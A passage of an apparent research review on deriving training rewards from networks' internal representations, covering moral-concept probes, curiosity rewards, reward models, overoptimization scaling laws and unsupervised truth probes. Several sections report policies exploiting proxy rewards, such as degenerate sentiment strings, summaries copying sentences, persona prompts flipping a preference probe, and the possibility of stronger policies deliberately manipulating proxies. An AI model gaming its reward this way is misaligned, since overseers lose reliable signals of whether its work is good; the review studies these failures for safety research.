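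Emotional tone also affects models' moral judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave the narrator of a moral situation positive or negative emotions without changing the action. Models judged the action more acceptable when the emotions were positive and less acceptable when they were negative, and these shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. More capable models were less susceptible.

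But tone can't explain everything, because the probes in *BACH-V* distinguish curiosity from courage even though both sound positive. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct kinds of moral concern in models' activations, separated much as they are in human-labeled text.

The maze results are harder to interpret. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.12 between the welfare axis and a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. This is weak, though random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine closer to zero. Williams argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish states that work like pleasure or pain from preferences, role-play or judgments about value. An accurate judgment about value would be enough for a reward based on human wellbeing.

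### Agreement with people

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) make the most direct comparison with human judgments. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Around 41 people rated each version for morality, and a similar number rated it for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

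Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings agreed closely with people's, with a correlation of 0.97. Its grammar ratings were less reliable because they also depended on morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. In a second set of sentences, the model rated the price of an object irrelevant to the action, such as a watch. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action but only 0.30 with the actual price. Reversing the moral direction in the model's activations raised the correlation with actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

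Moral goodness can be decoded, affects behavior and agrees with human judgment in these cases, but it also gets mixed up with other kinds of "good". Large closed models did not show the grammar problem. The sentences described acts whose morality nearly everyone agrees on, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer drugs. None of these studies tested anything like Byrnes's endless computer game, where a concept's usual associations no longer hold.

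A model's idea of what is good can also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted a probe to the preferences Gemma-3-27B showed when choosing between pairs of tasks. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the model's preferences on topics left out of the fitting. Steering with the probe changed how often the model chose a given task from about 1% to 99%, but had no comparable effect in a larger Qwen model.

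With Gemma in its normal assistant role, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. A control probe, fitted to a separate model that only encodes text, did not show this reversal. The reversal could be a problem even for a frozen reader, since a policy might learn to write text that puts the reader into a different character, changing what it rewards.

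## Curiosity rewards computed from an agent's own world model

Most of the studies of value concepts read a network without training it on the result. Curiosity rewards are the oldest working case of doing both. A curiosity reward measures how badly an agent's world model predicted what happened next, so the agent gets more reward for going where its predictions are poor. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose first version of the reward was the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one.

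Curiosity rewards help when ordinary rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for finding the exit of a large maze may wander at random for its whole training run without ever receiving a reward to learn from. A curiosity reward gives it feedback at every step.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting the next state is hard when the state is an image. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict every pixel, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves have no effect on it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module measures the error in a learned summary of the image instead. Write s for the current game screen, a for the agent's action and s′ for the next screen. Each step then goes as follows:

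1. An encoder φ turns each screen into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action a, and predicts the next list. Call its prediction p.
4. The agent receives the reward r = (η/2) · ‖p − φ(s′)‖².

The double bars mean that we subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. The number η scales the reward.

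The encoder learns from the inverse model's task. Telling a left turn from a right turn requires encoding things that turning changes, such as the position of a wall, but encoding the leaves would not help. The forward model learns from its own errors, so the reward for a familiar situation fades and the agent has to look for reward in less familiar ones.

A policy gradient trains a separate policy network on the curiosity reward plus any points from the game. Byrnes sees a similar separation in the brain.

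Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity module in a nine-room maze based on the game Doom, where the only reward was for reaching a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the standard learning algorithm never found it, but the same algorithm with the module found it every time. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, while a version that predicted raw pixels always failed. When the team covered 40% of the screen with random noise, the module still got a perfect score at the shorter distance, while the pixel version did much worse than before.

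In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity got through about 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. A related agent got worse with further training on the third level. It could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its behavior slowly deteriorated.

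### Why the encoder must not make prediction easy

The encoder determines what counts as an error, so its training matters. If it were trained only to reduce the forward model's error, the easiest solution would be to encode every screen identically.

In a world with two rooms, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", a sensible encoder might set φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 1. An untrained forward model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 at every step, and the agent keeps getting a reward until the model learns the rules. If the encoder instead sets φ(A) = φ(B) = 0, the forward model predicts 0 and is always right. In this failure, which researchers call collapse, the reward is zero everywhere, even in a room the agent has never entered, because the encoding contains no information about the world.

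The inverse model must predict the action from the encodings before and after it, which discourages the encoder from giving both rooms the same code. If the rooms are encoded as 0 and 1, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean "stay", while (0, 1) and (1, 0) mean "switch". If both rooms are encoded as 0, every pair is (0, 0) and doesn't indicate which action was taken. The inverse model then makes errors, and training to reduce them pushes the encoder to give the rooms different codes.

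Pathak and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether the forward model's error also trains the encoder. They describe the features as a product of the inverse task, but their training objective adds both losses, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's error and 0.2 on the forward model's. As written, this objective allows the forward error to change the encoder. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, describe the original encoder as learning from the inverse loss alone. Their own system deliberately trains the encoder on both losses and doesn't collapse, so the inverse task seems to be enough to prevent collapse whether or not the forward loss also trains the encoder.

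They also tried removing the inverse task. In a simulation where an agent pushes a block, a linear probe recovered 99% of the variation in the agent's position from the normal encoder, but only 29% from the encoder without the inverse task. For the opening of a robot gripper, the figure fell from 99% to 27%, but for an agent's position in a simple two-room world it fell only from 100% to 83%. The collapse was usually partial, which is harder to notice than a complete collapse, where the encoder returns the same numbers for every input.

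Any readout from a network that is still learning could collapse, but how easy the collapse is to notice depends on the concept being read. A collapsed curiosity signal gives no reward, and the agent visibly stops exploring. But a truth probe on a collapsed network might give every statement the same high score, which would look like success.

When Ivashkov and colleagues added a dot that moved at random, their encoder, which learns from the agent's actions, ignored it, as they had hoped. But they acknowledge that such an encoder may also discard information that later tasks need, if that information is unrelated to the agent's actions during training. This could easily include information about a stranger's wellbeing.

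### Fixed random features

Another way to prevent training from collapsing the encoder is to leave it untrained. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with agents that received no reward except curiosity. They argued that good features should be compact, keep the important information, and stay the same during training. An encoder with random, fixed weights meets the last condition but may not meet the other two.

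Agents using random features did surprisingly well, collecting more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for features learned from the inverse task. The learned features did better than random features in 55% of the games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. An agent using random features discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

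Learned features had a clearer advantage when agents moved to new levels. After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of feature did better on the second level than agents that started from scratch. On the third level, which has a different color scheme, only the learned features helped. Burda and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because it comes from a single game.

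Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) simplified the method further by removing the forward model. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x), and a second network learns to match it with its own output g(x). The reward is the squared error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖². This error is small for screens like those the agent has often seen and large for new ones, so it serves as a measure of novelty.

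On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, this method averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without the bonus, and an average human player scores 4,753. The best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. These were record results at the time, but the method did not help in every game. It scored −3 on Pitfall!, where humans average 6,464, and did slightly worse on Solaris than the algorithm without the bonus.

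Burda and colleagues warn that unless the screens are carefully rescaled, the output of even a fixed random encoder may hardly vary and carry little information about them.

Researchers who want to reward truth or wellbeing must also choose between a fixed reader and one that keeps learning. A fixed network with random weights can work for curiosity rewards, because almost any features can distinguish a new room from an old one. But an untrained network has no concept of honesty to read, so a fixed reader for truth or wellbeing has to be a copy of a trained network.

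### The noisy television

Suppose we add a third action to the two-room world, a button that sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The forward model's best possible prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 however long it trains. Every other error shrinks toward zero, so the agent ends up pressing the button forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that keeps watching a television showing static.

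In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while curious agents in a maze with no television usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed learning with both random and learned features, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after enough training.

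The inverse task protected Pathak's agent against noise on the screen, but it can't protect an agent that can change the channel. To identify that action, the encoder has to represent the change in the picture. Keeping the world model separate from the policy doesn't help either, because the policy still determines which observations the world model receives.

The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen learned to move back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict which room it would end up in. It averaged 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because f(x) is a deterministic function of the screen. But once its agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping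 over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their past experience.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) describes one remedy, which is to train several forward models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. The predictions differ in an unexplored room, but all the models eventually predict 0.5 for the coin toss, so the reward disappears. The drawback is that training and running several models takes more compute.

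Another remedy, also proposed by Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in error after the world model has learned from an observation. Bhaskara and Wang put both of his rewards into one formula:

reward = current error − error that will remain after training

His first reward sets the second term to zero, as if everything were predictable. His second reward estimates that term using the error after one more training step. Bhaskara and Wang train a small extra network, a critic, to predict the term. For the coin toss, the reward becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while a room that the model can still learn about keeps its full reward. In a small grid world with some random squares, their reward produced a more accurate world model than raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. They did not compare their reward with disagreement.

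*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used a related measure of learning progress and compared it with more of the other methods. In one test, an agent had to explore the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. The noisy version added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds some of the methods covered.

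| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in inverse-task features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but learning progress was not the best method without noise. With noise, its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation between its five runs. The features from the inverse task did worst of the seven methods tested, as we would expect when the agent itself can trigger the noise.

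### Curiosity in language models

Recent work applies these rewards to language models, mostly to stop training from narrowing the range of answers a model gives. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds an intrinsic curiosity module to ordinary training on human preferences. The text so far takes the place of the game screen, and the next token takes the place of the action, so the model earns extra reward for less familiar continuations.

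Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compute novelty directly from a language model's activations. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the final layer's activations, averaged over each answer, give a list h. The bonus for an answer is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The matrix Σ describes which directions the group already covers, and dividing by it shrinks the bonus for answers that point the same way as many others. Suppose three answers have the lists (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with λ = 1 for simplicity. The first two get a bonus of 1/3 each, and the third gets 1/2 because no other answer points the same way.

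Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to a reward for correct answers and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, the trained model was as likely to find a correct answer within 80 attempts as a model trained without the bonus was within 256. In a separate test, where they used the bonus only to choose among finished answers, it did little for the weakest models or made their results worse. It also failed when they increased the randomness of the model's writing, probably because incoherent text looks novel too. This resembles the noisy television, except that the model produces the noise.

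*CDE* (2025) uses an even simpler signal, the model's perplexity on its own answer, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. According to the paper, an unlimited bonus for high perplexity would encourage strange, inaccurate answers, so *CDE* caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), object to calling this curiosity. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for what they will teach it, and retain what it learns. Perplexity measures the model's own output, and a model can be unsure of its wording for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. By this standard, the bonus from Tuyls and colleagues measures variety, which helps in finding correct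 answers but isn't learning about an environment. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) is closer to the original idea. Its agent, which handles images and text, explores to test and correct its beliefs about its surroundings.

### How truth and wellbeing differ from curiosity

The noisy television shows that even curiosity rewards are proxies, because high prediction error does not always mean the agent is learning. Researchers could fix this proxy using the world model's errors before and after training, which they already had. The next observation also provides the correct answer for each prediction, without extra labeling. If a policy finds a trick that produces high errors, the forward model trains on the results, and the reward from that trick soon falls unless the trick depends on real randomness.

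A truth probe has neither advantage. The next line of text doesn't reveal whether the last statement was true, and a frozen probe will keep rewarding the same trick throughout training. Comparing the probe's scores before and after training doesn't help, because the scores don't distinguish a false statement that scores 0.9 from a true one that does.

This also explains why curiosity's successes are weak evidence for the wider proposal. In Pong, Burda and colleagues' curious agent learned to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, while its score leveled off. When both players were curious, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software. This was a good result for a study of curiosity, since winning wasn't the aim. But an AI meant to promote human flourishing would fail if it pursued an equally unexpected version of it, even if its readout was high.

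The technique may be more useful as a warning signal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes high prediction error instead of rewarding it, and applies this to best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A large error suggests that an answer is unlike the data the predictor was trained on, and the reward model's scores are less reliable for such answers. Byrnes's safeguard of rejecting plans when an AI's concepts start to break down would need a detector of this kind. Researchers have disagreed about how well prediction errors identify unfamiliar inputs, but *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that the method can work for language models if implemented carefully.

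## Reward models as heads on pretrained language models

A language model gets no automatic feedback on whether people will like its answer, so developers use a reward model to predict this. The standard reward model is a pretrained language model with a new output layer. One of the main training signals for chatbots is therefore already computed from a network's activations.

### Building a reward model

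Developers usually replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that returns a single number, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes:

r = w · h

According to Lambert, h is by default the list of activations at the last token of the combined prompt and answer. The new layer is called a head, and its weights w start out random.

The training data are comparisons, because people grade inconsistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted over time. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects comparisons to scores:

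P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

loss = −log P(the choice the person made)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is sigmoid(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B, and the larger loss changes the weights more. In both cases, the update raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the prediction and the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

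### From Atari to chatbots

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), annotators compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.

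Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories more vividly, and people preferred the new continuations 86% of the time. Summarization went less well: after 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied sentences from the article, though labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted.

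Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labelers more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions with 40 contractors. Labelers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say this aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

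### How much of the reward comes from existing concepts

The head is a linear probe without the sigmoid. If engineers froze the layers beneath it, the difference between two rewards would be w · (h_A − h_B), and Bradley-Terry training would fit a probe to differences between activations. FAR AI's test of pleasantness used similar differences. For Ziegler's GPT-2, such a head would learn just 1,280 weights and could only reweight what the network already represented.

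Developers usually train the layers beneath the reward head as well as the head itself, as Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Preference Representations*. For GPT-2, this adjusts 774 million parameters. If the network has no clear representation of what labelers approve of, training can create one in the activations that the head takes as input. An accurate reward model is therefore weak evidence that the network represented the concept before this training.

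Wang and colleagues offer a rough measure of what this training adds. They froze various networks and trained classifiers to detect six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness, from the activations a reward head would use. The classifiers averaged 75.2% accuracy on a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79.6% on a reward model trained from the same network on a large set of preferences. Accuracy improved most for harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, but rose only from 69.4% to 72.6% for correctness.

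These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes its baselines as having had some preference training too, so the comparison may not be between untouched and trained features. Also, five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave the most common answer every time. The harmlessness result is more informative and suggests that much of the relevant information is available before large-scale preference training. A direct test would use the same labels to train a head on a frozen pretrained model and to train a full reward model, then optimize a policy against each.

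Freezing a pretrained network's features wouldn't remove the labelers' biases. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A pretrained network presumably represents length, so a head trained on its frozen features could learn the same bias.

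A trained reward model normally stays fixed while the policy learns, which makes it a frozen reader. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a live reader, with the reward model and the policy sharing one network. They hoped the reward model would adapt as the policy changed and be harder to exploit, but several attempts failed. They had at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model, compared with 2 million practice answers for the policy. Keeping the reward model accurate required training it on the same labels many times, which made it overfit.

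### Labels from other models

With AI feedback, developers can train a reward model on a language model's comparisons, using the same loss. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that some methods skip the reward model and take the score directly from the source of the feedback. Wang and colleagues describe AI feedback as a way to reduce labeling costs. AI feedback also draws on the labeling model's concepts, but through its written judgments rather than its activations. If Young's latent value hypothesis is right, those judgments can express values that have little effect on the model's ordinary writing. Other methods choose labels by how well they fit together, without human involvement.

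A reward model trained on another model's labels can inherit that model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. This setup is useful for experiments because researchers can treat the labeling model's scores as the truth and measure exactly how far the reward model's scores differ from them.

### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier seen a cruder version of this problem when they rewarded positive sentiment with no KL penalty, and the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

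Measuring this effect precisely required far more human judgments than Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and measured the results with the gold reward.

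They used two methods of optimization. One was best-of-n selection among the policy's answers, which changes its output by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with a policy gradient. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

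Here α describes the initial improvement, β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the gold reward, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward R peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, R falls to 0.75. Choosing from the larger set would give a worse answer, even though the proxy would score it higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

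Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Under the formula, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the maximum R from 1.4 to 1.8. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

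A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They suggest two main reasons why the true reward improves more slowly than the proxy and then falls. The first is noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variances 1 and 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average only 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, points of true reward. This slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the reversal mostly to the second cause, answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were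 always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

A probe for honesty or wellbeing could fail in both ways even on a frozen network, because changes to the text alone caused all of the damage in these experiments.

A common remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If this happens k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. The new labels would reduce errors on unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

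The gold reward was also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not detect cases where people's labels differ from what they want, including errors that most raters share. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for policies that can.

### Later evidence on the scaling laws

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula from reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for overoptimization is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula.

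Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, for an idealized model, that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The labels cover at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one among them. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. With p = 0.5 and no limit on K, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow roughly with log M, since going further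 risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fully trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted finished answers without training a policy.

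Such slow returns make it more attractive to use concepts that a network already has. The proof doesn't account for these concepts, because it assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. But the proxies in the experiment were pretrained networks that could generalize between answers, and their returns still diminished in the same way.

### Reward models with visible features

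A standard head combines thousands of activations with no obvious individual meaning. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to build the reward from recognizable concepts instead, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and can approximately rebuild the activations from those features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

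They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model as it processed ordinary text. Then they removed the layers above, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and added a head:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

Each z is the strength of one feature, and each w is its weight in the reward. Their largest model has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active for any answer. They trained the head and the language model's remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. GPT-4o then described the features based on texts that activated them. A feature for harmful advice had a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations had a positive weight. Increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the rewards on a set of safety questions but barely changed them on unrelated questions.

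On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, this model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model based on Llama 8B and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the autoencoder's features with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features learned from ordinary text helped.

The features in the reward may no longer mean what they did after pretraining, because preference training changed the layers that feed the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder's own weights were frozen. The descriptions can also overstate what a feature detects. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might learn to earn that part of the reward by adding a polite closing line. Researchers could spot this by looking at the feature,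 which is harder with an ordinary head. RewardBench 2 doesn't test for such problems, because it scores finished answers and involves no policy trained against the reward.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* looks for a reward signal in a language model without a reward head. Its probes are small neural networks that use a frozen language model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, before it has written anything. They are trained on whether the finished answers were right, with no human preferences. Removing more than 99% of a probe's inputs hardly lowered its AUC, so the information it needs is in a few individual activations, which the paper calls value neurons.

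Setting the top 1% of these neurons to zero in a single layer reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers tested. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left it at 74.6%. In one layer, the same intervention hardly affected factual recall, which suggests that the neurons matter specifically for reasoning. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, whose removal might disrupt reasoning for other reasons. Even if the finding holds, these neurons track whether the model is likely to succeed at a task, not whether people would approve of the result.

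## Training labels drawn from a model's own consistency judgments

To avoid copying human mistakes, researchers have developed two methods of getting labels from a pretrained model without human-provided answers. Both look for answers that are consistent with one another, in the hope that true answers are more consistent than false ones.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A frozen language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same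 for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which word came last.

They then fit a linear probe without labels. If p⁺ is its readout for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its readout for the "No" text, the probe minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two readouts add up to 1. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the readouts is near 0.

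Suppose the probe returns p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3 for the question about cats. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. Two readouts of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, while readouts of 1 and 0 would give a loss of 0. The researchers answer the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75, meaning yes.

Readouts of 0 and 1, which would mean that cats are not mammals, also have a loss of 0, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose the direction without labels.

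The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the model still represented the right answer while writing the wrong one. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so those models couldn't be used to test this.

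### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it returns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and the reverse for all others. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could produce these outputs, so the team also ran experiments.

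One experiment used film reviews to test probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them had instead learned to detect the added word, and did so perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics accurately. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

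Farquhar and colleagues also compared the probes with principal component analysis, which does not use logical consistency. The two made similar predictions, which suggests that a feature's prominence matters more than its consistency. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise notes that any yes-no variable should show this kind of consistency, and reports that the method does not reliably find a good probe on every dataset.

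Adding more rules of logic may not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge.

### Scoring labels by how well they predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), introduced, adds a further requirement: the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. The method puts the other labeled examples in a prompt, followed by the example in question, and reads the probability that a pretrained model gives to its label. The scores are

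mutual predictability = sum over examples of log P(label | example, all other labeled examples)

total score = α · mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. What counts as a contradiction depends on the task. In mathematics, two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct. In comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

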